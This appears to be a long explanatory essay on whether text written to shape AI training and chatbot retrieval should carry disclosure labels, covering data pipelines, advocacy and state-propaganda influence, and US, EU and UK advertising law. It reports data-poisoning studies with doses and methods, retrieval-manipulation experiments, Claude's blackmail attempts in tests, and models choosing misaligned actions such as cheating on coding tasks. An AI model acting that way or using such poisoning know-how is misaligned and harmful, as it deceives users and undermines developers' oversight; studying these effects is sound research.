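# Provenance and disclosure rules for content written to influence AI training

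## What is text written to influence AI training, and who writes it?

Text written to influence AI training is text published at least partly so that an AI model will learn from it and behave differently. Its writers include essayists, marketing agencies, advocacy groups, governments and AI researchers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, most of it copied from public web pages. What a model can tell a user about a hotel, a war or a politician therefore depends partly on what those pages contain.

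Magazine readers expect paid articles to carry a label such as "sponsored". Text written to influence AI training usually has no such label, and whether it should is an open question. The answer depends first on how a page gets into a model's training data.

### How a web page reaches a model

Developers start with a crawl, in which a program follows links across the web and saves a copy of each page. Many use the free archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit, and the larger companies also run their own crawlers. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists public internet text first, then material from partners, then material from users, trainers and researchers.

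Most companies don't publish the next steps, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the numbers for one family of models. The team began with 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents gathered up to the end of 2024. Filters removed spam and adult sites, pages of extreme length, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and non-English pages, which left 38.8 billion documents. Deduplication then removed exact copies, near copies and passages that recurred across pages, cutting the pool to 9.7 billion. A classifier sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, and the team drew more heavily on the higher grades. The final training mix contained about 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one for every 80 in the crawl.

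None of these steps checks who paid for a page or why. Deduplication reduces a press release that a hundred sites repeat word for word to one document, but a hundred differently worded versions may all survive. That favours writers who can easily produce many versions, which now means writers with a language model. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on a newer model, describes much the same sequence plus a stage in which language models grade each page and the developers keep only the pages with high grades, a stage that fluent, well-organised persuasive text would probably pass.

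Pretraining comes next. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, or word fragment, in each text, and every error slightly adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Olmo 3's pretraining mix held 5.9 trillion tokens. In midtraining, a shorter stage that follows, developers use a smaller and more carefully chosen set, which for Olmo 3 was 100 billion tokens. A document in the midtraining set has much more influence than one in the general crawl. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) got most of the effect they wanted by adding documents only in the last tenth of training. Finally, in post-training, developers use example conversations and preferred answers to shape the model into an assistant.

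Retrieval is separate from training. The chatbot searches the web while it answers and writes its reply from a few pages, without changing its weights. Kate Klonick and Renée DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, describe training and retrieval as distinct pipelines and point out that a model may look up different sources from those it learned from. According to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training text and OAI-SearchBot to collect search results, and Anthropic also uses separate crawlers for the two. A site owner can allow one crawler and block the other in robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers may copy.

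The two routes also differ greatly in speed. Caucus AI, a company that studies chatbots' political answers, found that new text on Wikipedia reached a chatbot's answer in about 12 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026). The Wikipedia copy in Olmo 3's pretraining mix dated from March 2023, though the model came out in late 2025. An edit can therefore appear in an answer within minutes but be missing from the Wikipedia text used to train a model released two years later. Conversely, if an owner deletes a page after the crawl, no search will find it, but whatever the model learned from it stays in the weights. A chatbot can also link to a page it retrieves, so users can check the page for a label, but text absorbed in training normally comes without a link.

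### The writers and their motives

Essayists have argued for the practice most openly. Dan Kagan-Kans, in The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, traces the serious discussion to the pseudonymous writer Gwern. Gwern's *You Should Write More Online* argues that people who stay offline are erasing their facts, values and preferences from future models, and Gwern would pay to be sure of a place in training corpora. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted the argument in *The wisdom of Gwern, why should you write?*, an August 2024 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, and then made his own version of it in a Bloomberg column, *If You Are Reading This, AI, Please Be Kind* (2025). He wants to teach the models things and shift their opinions, since people who once used Google will get those facts and opinions from a chatbot. He also hopes that models will come to treat him as important, which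 he admits is conjecture, and he sees a kind of intellectual immortality in a machine that can tell his great-grandchildren what he thought.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, is doubtful about the value of writing for AIs. In *Writing For The AIs*, he accepts that teaching models what he knows is useful, but only until they can review the evidence as well as he can. Persuasion seems harder to him. He argues that on a sensitive subject such as religion, companies will train the model towards neutrality whatever the corpus contains. Even if they don't, he sees little role for a single essay. If the model averages over everything it has read, the essay will have almost no effect among millennia of writing on the subject, and if a sufficiently capable model reasons through the question itself, it won't need the essay.

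Alexander's dilemma is a good argument about subjects like atheism, on which the corpus is vast, but a much weaker one about obscure subjects. The corpus may hold only a few dozen pages on a regional hotel chain or a candidate for a state legislature, so anyone who writes a few dozen more considerably changes its coverage of that subject. This is the kind of influence people pay for, and the dilemma doesn't address it.

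In *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke agrees that trying to shape a model's personality is hopeless. He wants chatbots to pass his ideas on to other engineers, whether through training or search, so he writes more and avoids paywalls but doesn't change his style. A contributor to Daily Nous' *Influential Ideas in an AI Era* thinks that Cowen affects models mainly because so many people cite and debate him, and that his own words in the corpus matter little by comparison.

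Marketing agencies sell generative engine optimization (GEO), also called answer engine optimization, which means writing and arranging web content so that AI systems cite or repeat it. Kagan-Kans reports that public relations people recommend clear structure, stated intentions and plenty of headings. Much of this aims at retrieval, but the sales material also covers training. Brass-SEO's *Is Your Site in the Data That Trained ChatGPT?* (2026) tells site owners that their pages have quite possibly been used to train a model already. Temso, which sells tools for tracking AI crawlers, warns that if a company blocks training crawlers, future models will learn about its brand from other people's websites. These pitches show that agencies present inclusion in training data as valuable, but they are not evidence that the method works.

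US candidates have begun to do the same work for themselves. Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat running for Missouri's legislature, found that chatbots knew little about him, The Straits Times reported in July 2026. On the advice of CampSight, a tool from the progressive group Run for Something Action Fund, he added a question-and-answer page to his campaign site. A chatbot that had recommended his opponent then appeared to favour him. This is only one anecdote, and chatbots often answer the same question differently on different days. If the page did cause the change, it almost certainly did so through retrieval, because companies do not retrain models between a candidate's visits to a chatbot. Much of the public evidence about "influencing AI" consists of similar cases, which cannot be used to determine the effects of training.

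Some advocacy groups try to influence AI training. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a loose coalition of volunteers, add passages about animal welfare to Wikipedia articles on fast-food chains, politicians and similar subjects. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) counts 125 such edits across 115 pages and describes them as factual, sourced and within Wikipedia's rules. Gnauck belongs to the group. The paper recommends the method to other advocates, partly because it argues that developers give Wikipedia extra weight. Olmo 3 is a counterexample, since Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied 0.04 percent of its pretraining tokens, about their share of the pool from which the tokens were drawn. A related study, *Assert, don't describe* (2026), calls language models the "second audience" for advocates' prose and tests which writing styles transfer a stance to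 a model. *Make the Future Non-Human Beings Deserve*, an appeal from CaML and Sentient Futures, invites the public to generate stories about AI systems that protect animals, with $5,000 in prizes. It promises to offer the collection directly to AI companies for midtraining instead of relying on web crawls.

Governments have more money to spend on such text and more reason to hide their spending. Brazilek and colleagues mention state-backed takeovers of entire Wikipedia language editions. These takeovers predate chatbots, but the resulting text now also enters training corpora. Israel has funded websites built with chatbots in mind, and those sites carried labels.

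AI researchers write text for AI training because they worry about what models learn from stories about AI. Shallow Review's *Hyperstition studies* describes a suspected loop in which people write about machines that betray their makers, the stories enter the training data, and the models learn to act the same way. A "hyperstition" is a story that helps to make itself true. Tice and colleagues generated nearly 15 million synthetic documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and film plots, in which AI systems face a temptation and either resist it or give in. They trained their own models on these documents and released the data.

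Aaron Silverbook proposed a more public route in *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*. He guessed that the web held some 300 million words of fiction about well-behaved AI and that doubling it would cost about $7,000. Alexander's grant programme gave him $5,000. The blog post *Here's an Idea for You* (2025) quotes the announcement, in which Alexander recalls once proposing the scheme as a joke. Silverbook then released 5,000 machine-written novels, which he described in *Silicon Morality Plays*. Many were classic plots with a kindly AI companion added. His second report, *Special Persona Training*, covers 40,000 short stories about benevolent angelic beings. By then he had become more pessimistic about fiction as an efficient way to shape a model's character.

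### Why purpose is hard to pin down

The definition depends on the writer's purpose, so two identical pages could be classified differently because their writers had different intentions. Nearly all public text could be used for training, so everyone who posts online already writes for AI in a sense, as Cowen tells readers in *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*, a reprint of his column. A rule for all text that models learn from would cover the whole open web, while a rule for text written only to influence training would miss almost everyone described above, because their motives are mixed. The Wikipedia volunteers also want human readers to see their passages. Goedecke would be as happy with a human reader as with a model, and since he does not alter his style, his posts might read the same if he had never heard of training data.

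A label could state a text's purpose, but it could instead state who paid for the text, who wrote it, or whether a machine wrote it. People often confuse these, but machine authorship, for instance, is a poor guide to purpose. Chavda (2026) reports in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* that one in ten of 10,000 web pages sampled in July 2026 showed signs of AI writing or heavy AI editing. There is no reason to think that most of those pages were aimed at training, and Cowen's column, which was aimed at training, appeared under a human byline.

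Four cases show how the facts combine.

| Case | Who paid | Who wrote | Machine-written? | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A hotel chain pays a blogger for praise aimed at chatbots | The chain | The blogger | Perhaps | Selling rooms |
| (b) A government funds a site that looks like a think tank | The government | Contractors, under an institute's name | Perhaps | Changing what models say about its policies |
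| (c) Volunteers add sourced, accurate passages to Wikipedia for a cause | Nobody | The volunteers, often under usernames | No | Making the cause more prominent |
| (d) A researcher publishes thousands of stories about well-behaved AIs | The researcher or a small grant | A language model, on the researcher's instructions | Yes | Making future models behave well |

In case (a), the missing fact is the payment, which a familiar kind of label would disclose. In case (b), both the payer and the real author are hidden. Case (c) involves no payment to disclose, and every sentence may be true, with only the selection serving a cause. The researcher in case (d) may state the purpose on the project's front page, but a crawler that copies one story may not copy that statement.

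### The comparison with sponsored content

The argument for a label comes from native advertising, which is paid content made to look like the editorial content around it. Payment gives a writer a reason to praise a hotel whether or not it is any good, and the reader cannot detect the payment in the prose. A short label would disclose the payment without banning the content. The need for a label seems greater with chatbots, because their users have fewer clues. Someone reading a blog that praises the hotel can notice its other glowing reviews and grow suspicious. A chatbot's user sees the recommendation in the same tone as the rest of the answer, with no sign of where it came from.

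A sponsorship label works by changing what a person thinks while reading. A machine is the first reader of text written for training, and the person the text finally affects may never see the page. The label may not reach the machine either. Developers strip menus and boilerplate when they extract text, and Ettinger and colleagues also cut passages of 500 bytes or more that recur across documents, sometimes keeping only one copy. A standard disclosure in a website's footer is the kind of text these steps remove. A label has a better chance of working in retrieval, because the chatbot has access to the page as it answers and could pass on the warning. In training, only the developer is well placed to use the label, and could drop the page or give it less weight before any model learned from it.

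## Can such text change what a model says or does?

A labelling rule would require time and money from writers, hosts and AI developers, so the case for one depends on evidence that the text has effects. An effect can be slight, as when a model only becomes better at predicting a certain kind of text, or larger, as when it answers test questions differently. The effect that matters most to the public is a change in the answers they get from chatbots. Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model, so most experiments on training use small open models and do not test whether the public's chatbots would answer differently. Experiments on retrieval can use commercial chatbots directly. Their results are firmer but provide little evidence about training.

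### Wikipedia edits about animal welfare

The Pro-Animal Wikipedians' campaign of 125 edits is one of the few real campaigns that researchers have tried to trace into a model. Brazilek and colleagues, who all have ties to animal-welfare research organisations, ran three tests on small open Llama models.

They began with data attribution, a group of methods that estimate which training documents caused a given output. They paired 36 of the volunteers' passages with 36 other passages, such as company histories, from the same articles. For each question, the method ranked all 72 by how far training on the passage would move the model's weights in the same direction as training on the question. For 80 questions about animal welfare, the volunteers' passages took 68 percent of the top five places. For 90 questions about other matters involving the same companies and politicians, they took 52 percent,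 which is about what would be expected by chance.

Next, the team fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model (trained it a little further) on 118 of the volunteers' passages and 118 random passages from Wikipedia. For each passage, they estimated how much worse the model would have done on each question without it. In all five repetitions, the ten most influential passages for the animal-welfare questions came from the volunteers. Passages with dated commitments and named critics tended to rank high, and brief statements of a politician's position tended to rank low.

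Finally, they trained one copy of the small model only on the volunteers' passages and another only on the random ones, and compared their perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model's predictions are. A perplexity of 8 is about the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely next tokens. On animal-welfare text, the first copy scored 8.4 and the second 12.4, a difference of 32 percent. The original model scored 11.9, so training on the volunteers' passages lowered perplexity by 29 percent. The abstract describes the test passages as held out, but according to the methods section, the team tested the copies on the same two sets of passages used to train them. If that is right, part of the improvement comes from memorizing those passages.

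None of these tests compared the volunteers' passages with animal-welfare text by anyone else. In the ranking test, the control passages came from the same articles, but in the other two they were random passages on unrelated subjects. The results therefore show that text about animal welfare has the most influence on questions about animal welfare, which is unsurprising, but they don't isolate the effect of the volunteers' particular choices. The team also acknowledges that it didn't examine what a chatbot says in conversation.

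Brazilek and colleagues argue that the effect persists in the largest models, diluted only two to five times, because developers repeat Wikipedia during training and other sources report the same facts. I think this calculation is the weakest part of the paper.

The small model's original corpus had about a trillion tokens, but the measured effects came from fine-tuning on 236 passages, half of them the volunteers' own. The same passages would be a much smaller share of a full training corpus. The edits have probably reached commercial models, since developers train on Wikipedia, but nobody has measured whether a chatbot now answers differently about a supermarket's eggs.

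### How much text a change requires

One widely quoted result suggests that very little text is enough. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents could plant a narrow, low-stakes behaviour in a model. The number was about the same for every model size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest (Davies and Gal, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*), so the number of documents mattered much more than their share of the corpus.

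This result doesn't show that 250 blog posts can change a model's opinion of a hotel chain. The rest of the corpus had no bearing on the planted behaviour, so no other document counteracted it. On most matters of opinion, a corpus already contains competing text. The team also measured the behaviour before post-training, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours.

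Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested text much closer to marketing. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included a small amount of text promoting one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured each model's preference by comparing the probabilities it gave to two sentences that differed only in the company names. Without the planted text, the largest model preferred the promoted company 52.5 percent of the time, close to an even split. That rose to 71.5 percent when the planted text made up 0.1 percent of the training tokens, and to 63.7 percent when it made up 0.001 percent.

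Most of this effect disappeared when the team trained the models to follow instructions, using data with no planted text. In the two largest models, a shift of 11 to 21 points shrank to between 1 and 3 points. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect at the highest dose, and the two largest kept under 15 percent. These models are tiny by current standards, and the trend may not hold for larger ones. A three-point shift could also be worth money to a company that would otherwise be recommended as often as its rival. Still, this is the most direct evidence on brand preferences, and it suggests that opinions are harder to plant durably than isolated behaviours.

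### State media

The best evidence that an interested party's text has already affected commercial models through training comes from research on governments. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, reports six linked studies, five of them on China.

The researchers first searched CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl, for wording from newspaper articles scripted by the Chinese government and from articles on an official app for political education. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language part, shared long sequences of words with these sources, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword. Only 12 percent of the matching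 documents came from a known government or news site. Most of the wording had therefore spread to other sites before the crawl, and a label on the original page could easily have been lost when the text was copied.

The researchers continued pretraining Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had seen little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news from the same dates and on the same topics, and a third on random Chinese web pages. They then gave each version ordinary post-training in English and asked it questions about China in Chinese. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered more favourably about China's government than the original model almost 80 percent of the time. The other two corpora also made answers more favourable, but the effect was weaker. When asked whether China is an autocracy,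 the original model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and described China's system as a people's democracy.

Unlike the Wikipedia study, this experiment measured the model's answers and compared the scripted text with other text on the same subjects. But it added the scripted text near the end of training, in a language in which the model had little proficiency, which probably made the effect larger than it would be in a broad multilingual corpus.

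Waight and colleagues could not run the experiment on commercial models, so they looked for signs of the same influence. When given the first half of a distinctive phrase from state media, the models completed it 3 to almost 10 percent of the time, which suggests that they had seen it in training. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government in 75.3 percent of cases, compared with about half for questions on other subjects. Across 37 countries whose national language is little used elsewhere, models also tended to describe the government more favourably in that language if the country's press was less free. The team reports replicating three of the studies on the newest models available at publication.

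Each of these patterns has other possible explanations. People writing in Chinese may be more favorable to China, for example, even without a government script. The authors accept that no single study is decisive and argue that media control best explains all six together. That seems reasonable, though the link to commercial models remains correlational. They also think the influence has so far been an unintentional by-product of propaganda for human readers. A rule that covered only text written for training would miss such material. A later paper, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), identifies state media from 136 countries in pretraining corpora but examines the effect on answers through retrieval.

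### Stories about how AI behaves

Tice and colleagues tested whether training on text about AI systems changes how a model behaves. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens and midtrained on another 50 billion. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus the team's synthetic documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. These documents showed AI misbehaving for one model and behaving well for the other.

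The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The team had generated thousands of documents for each scenario drawn from articles, but none for the scenarios drawn from textbooks. The figures measure how often, before post-training, each model chose the misaligned action, the one that went against its developers' intentions.

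| Training text | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and their effect carried over to scenarios that the documents did not cover. It also persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on good examples. However, the model trained on bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training.

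These effects are large, but the test was artificial. Choosing between two written options is very different from acting in a real situation. The post-training also did not target the risks in the scenarios, and the team could afford only one training run per condition. The added documents made up a much larger share of the corpus than any volunteer could expect to supply through the open web.

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI tested the same documents on a stronger model, one the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and reasoning, but left out safety training because it might have hidden or strengthened the effect.

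On the two-option scenarios, the copies ranked in the order that Tice and colleagues would predict, though with smaller gaps. The differences mostly vanished on more realistic tests. In conversation, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones scored about the same on most tests, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as coding tasks it could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

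Both studies found that such documents change behaviour in situations close to those they describe, and that stories about bad AI don't necessarily make the finished model worse. Their results differ on how far the benefit of good examples extends. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens and suggests that this may have been too few. But Tice and colleagues got most of their effect with about 500 million tokens late in training, so the amount probably isn't the whole explanation. The heavier reasoning training and the more realistic tests seem more likely causes.

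According to Euronews (2026), Anthropic believes that online portrayals of AI as evil and bent on self-preservation were the original source of blackmail attempts by its commercial model Claude in tests. It says that later models never blackmailed anyone, after training that included ethical reasoning and positive portrayals of AI. Anthropic can see its own training data, so its opinion deserves some weight. But it chose and delivered the corrective text itself, so its success is weak evidence that stories on a public website would have the same effect.

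### What retrieval can do within a week

Researchers can test retrieval by publishing a page and watching what commercial chatbots do with it. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested ten services this way, including ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity, Grok and DeepSeek. They invented a concept that had no presence on the web, posted articles about it on nine public sites and asked the services about it every day. Within seven days, eight of the ten had cited the articles. After a service first cited them, on average 63 percent of its answers cited them again and 32 percent repeated a distinctive detail the team had invented.

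The team had much less success with articles that took a position on an already widely discussed subject, and with articles about an invented product. Only three services cited the opinion articles, and only three cited the product articles. Even after the first citation, fewer than 5 percent of answers on either subject repeated a planted detail. DeepSeek cited none of the articles on any of the three subjects. In a further trial with ten invented subjects, such as foods and places, nine led to at least one citation or planted detail, but the tenth led to neither on any service.

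Where the text appeared also mattered. Forty posts on a self-hosted blog earned no citation in a week, while a single article on a site that the services already cited was often enough. The team then paid a commercial vendor $14. The vendor put 13 posts about an invented research method online within half an hour, and the Chinese chatbot Doubao cited one of them within another hour. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such vendors succeed.

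An older case shows that a statement of purpose may do little to help. ThePrint describes a researcher who posted two papers about an invented disease, one of which said that it was made up. Within weeks, by mid-April 2024, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity were treating the disease as real. The speed suggests that they retrieved the papers through search rather than learning about the disease in training. Liu and colleagues exclude training from their study, so their results cannot show what would remain in a model's weights after the pages were gone.

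### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known claim about deliberate influence on AI concerns the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, says the network produced more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently with the main aim of flooding training data rather than reaching human readers. The model's developers filtered Russian state propaganda from their corpus. However, neither the volume of text nor the apparent aim shows that the network succeeded.

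In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33 percent of answers to relevant questions. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), an audit in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, found a much lower rate. The researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, repeating each question four times per chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21, or 5 percent, supported a false claim. Eight percent of the answers referred to a Pravda site, and most of those treated the claim as unverified or disputed.

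Differences in the questions and scoring may explain much of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for choosing obscure questions, withholding the full list and counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Their own 13 questions included five from NewsGuard, three about widely debunked claims and five about very specific Pravda stories. A different mix would have given a different rate, and 13 questions are too few to estimate what ordinary users see.

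Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references to Pravda to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Nearly all the references came in answer to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda's stories, including some about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. They reason that successful manipulation would have shown up across many kinds of question, and conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda for lack of better sources.

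The observation is convincing, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. Liu and colleagues' articles were certainly deliberate, and they also did best where nobody else had written anything. A propagandist who publishes millions of pages can fill gaps on purpose, or invent a story about which reliable sources have nothing to report. Alyukov and colleagues themselves acknowledge that someone may create such a gap artificially.

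Neither figure measures the effect of training. A link to a Pravda page is evidence that the model retrieved the page. Only four answers in the audit used such a link to support a false claim, so the source of most of the 21 false answers is unknown. Some may have come from the models' weights, but others may have come from different websites or error.

### The difference in scale

Through retrieval, a few posts can change a commercial chatbot's answers within days if the subject is obscure and the chatbot already uses the site where they appear. This is the effect that a small company or a candidate can realistically buy today.

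The training experiments needed far more text, or a favoured place in training. If the effect on opinions depends on the text's share of the corpus, Graf and colleagues' smallest dose of 0.001 percent would mean about 59 million tokens in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, or some 500 novels. A language model could write that much cheaply, although the developer's filters might remove much of it. If a fixed number of documents is enough, as it was for the narrow planted behaviour, the cost would be trivial. Nobody has published a test of which is true for opinions in a large commercial model.

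For now, the case for labelling text because of its effect in training is strongest for governments and other organisations that can publish on a very large scale. It is weaker for a blogger or a group of Wikipedia volunteers. Models may well train on their text, but no one has yet shown that this training changes a commercial chatbot's answers.

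## What do advertising and endorsement laws require, and do they cover text aimed at models?

In the United States, a hotel chain that pays a blogger for praise must make sure readers learn of the payment. This duty comes from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The Act doesn't define "deceptive", so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, has worked out the meaning through cases, policy statements and rules, always assuming that the reader is a person.

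### The test for deception

The FTC still uses the test for deception that it set out in a policy statement (FTC, 1983). An act is deceptive if it involves a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

The FTC does not have to prove that an advertisement fooled anyone, only that it was likely to. It considers the advertisement as a whole, so fine print may not correct a misleading headline. If the advertisement targets a particular group, such as people with a terminal illness, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond. It presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the advertiser intended it, and that express claims and intended implications are material.

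Omissions are harder to challenge because, according to a footnote in the statement, an omission can be lawful even if the missing information would have benefited consumers. It is deceptive only if it leaves some claim, practice or reasonable expectation misleading. A blogger who is paid to call a hotel the best in town implies an independent judgement, and most readers would give it less weight if they knew about the fee. Not disclosing the fee is therefore deceptive, however good the hotel is.

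### Paid endorsements

The FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) define an endorsement as a promotional message that consumers are likely to believe reflects the views or experience of someone other than the advertiser. The product can be a service, a brand, a company or a whole industry. The endorser can be an institution and need not exist. In 2023 the FTC widened the definition to include invented organisations and the supposed authors of fake reviews.

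A material connection is a tie between endorser and seller that might affect the credibility of the endorsement and that the audience does not reasonably expect. Money, free products, family relationships and even the chance of a prize can qualify. A film star who appears in a television commercial for food doesn't have to disclose the fee, because viewers assume the star was paid. A tennis player who praises an eye clinic on a talk show must disclose a contract with the clinic, because viewers probably wouldn't expect one.

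The disclosure must be "clear and conspicuous", which means difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. Online, it should be unavoidable. The FTC rejects a disclosure that appears only on an influencer's profile page or behind a link labelled "more". It also rejects one that is easy to read on a computer but not on a phone.

The blogger, the hotel chain and any agency between them may all be liable. The FTC expects advertisers to tell endorsers that they must disclose, to monitor what endorsers publish, and to act when they don't comply. Agencies may be liable if they hire and direct endorsers who hide a connection to the advertiser. That would include a GEO agency that buys unlabelled blog posts for a client.

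Some paid content is unlawful even with a label. If headphone makers pay a review site for higher rankings, the FTC regards the ranking as deceptive despite a disclosure, because the payments determine the order. It takes the same view of a manufacturer that pays customers $20 each for positive reviews on other companies' sites. A chatbot may well consult a list of "best hotels" when someone asks where to stay, and a sponsorship label won't make that list lawful if hotels can buy their places on it.

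### Advertisements that look like something else

The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015) covers native advertising. The agency traces its position to 1967 and 1968, when it considered a newspaper column that advertised local restaurants in the style of a feature article. The FTC concluded that the column needed a clear disclosure and suggested the word "ADVERTISEMENT".

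Later cases concerned an infomercial for sunglasses that was presented as a consumer programme, and a book advertisement printed to look like a review torn from a magazine. In a case closer to GEO, the FTC accused sellers of children's dietary supplements of running a website that falsely appeared to come from an independent scientific organisation.

An advertisement that misleads people about who is speaking can be deceptive even if every claim about the product is true. The label also has to appear early enough. If an advertisement appears among news headlines, a disclosure on the linked page comes too late.

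The FTC doesn't require disclosure for some paid product placement. When a branded product appears in an entertainment programme and nobody makes an objective claim about it, the agency thinks that knowing about the payment is unlikely to change viewers' decisions. This reasoning may not apply to text written to influence AI training. A story that repeatedly mentions a hotel's name alongside family holidays contains no claim for a human reader to evaluate, but a model might learn to associate the hotel with family holidays from many such stories.

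### Fake reviews and fines

The FTC says on its website that its Endorsement Guides "are not regulations". If an advertiser ignores them, the agency may bring a case under Section 5, but it must show that the conduct was deceptive. *What Can You Buy for $51,744*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, explains that even if the agency wins, it normally cannot collect a civil penalty for a violation of Section 5 alone. It can seek penalties when an advertiser violates an FTC rule or an earlier consent order.

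The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) is a binding rule of this kind. It bans:

- reviews and testimonials that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, used the product or had the experience described
- payment for consumer reviews on condition that they are positive or negative
- reviews by a company's own managers that don't disclose the relationship
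- false claims of independence by a review site that a company controls, if the site covers the company's own type of product.

The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), a template for notices to suspected violators, gives the maximum penalty as $53,088 per violation. *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025), in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), still listed that figure in July 2026. To illustrate the ban on fake independence, the letter cites a 2017 case against trampoline sellers who also ran supposedly unbiased review sites. The FTC had to bring that case under Section 5, but the same conduct would now expose the sellers to penalties. A hotel chain would also be exposed to penalties if it ran an "independent" comparison site built to feed chatbots.

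The rule applies less to ordinary paid blogging. It defines a consumer review as one published on a site or platform at least partly dedicated to collecting and displaying such reviews, and a personal blog usually isn't. If a blogger really stayed at the hotel and liked it but hides the fee, the rule probably doesn't apply unless the blogger counts as the chain's agent. The FTC could still act under Section 5, though normally without a penalty for a first offence.

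| US text | Status | What a breach can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | Binding statute | An order to stop; normally no civil penalty for a first breach |
| Deception statement (1983) | FTC's account of how it applies Section 5 | Nothing by itself; it guides Section 5 cases |
| Endorsement Guides (revised 2023) | Guidance | A possible Section 5 case |
| Statement on deceptively formatted advertisements (2015) | Guidance | A possible Section 5 case |
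| Fake-reviews rule (2024) | Binding regulation | Up to $53,088 per violation |

Marketing blogs sometimes announce stricter rules that don't exist. GStacker's *AEO Regulatory Compliance* (2026) tells businesses that since January 2026 they have had to attribute AI-written content designed to influence purchases. The FTC has issued no such rule. Its fake-reviews rule bans testimonials from invented customers, whether a person or a machine wrote them, but doesn't require a real customer to disclose help from a chatbot. The FTC also set aside its order against Rytr, whose writing tool allegedly generated false reviews, in response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

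### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The main EU law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. According to European Commission guidance, it covers dealings between businesses and consumers before, during and after a sale. An annex lists practices that are always unfair, so a regulator doesn't have to show that they would have changed the average consumer's decision. One is using editorial content in the media to promote a product without making clear that a trader paid for the promotion. Another, added by a 2019 amendment, is giving consumers search results without disclosing paid advertisements or payments for a higher ranking.

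The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 keeps the ban on undisclosed paid editorial content and adds one on fake reviews. Its consumer provisions, which took effect in April 2025, let the Competition and Markets Authority fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover without first going to court, a much greater threat to a large advertiser than an FTC order to stop.

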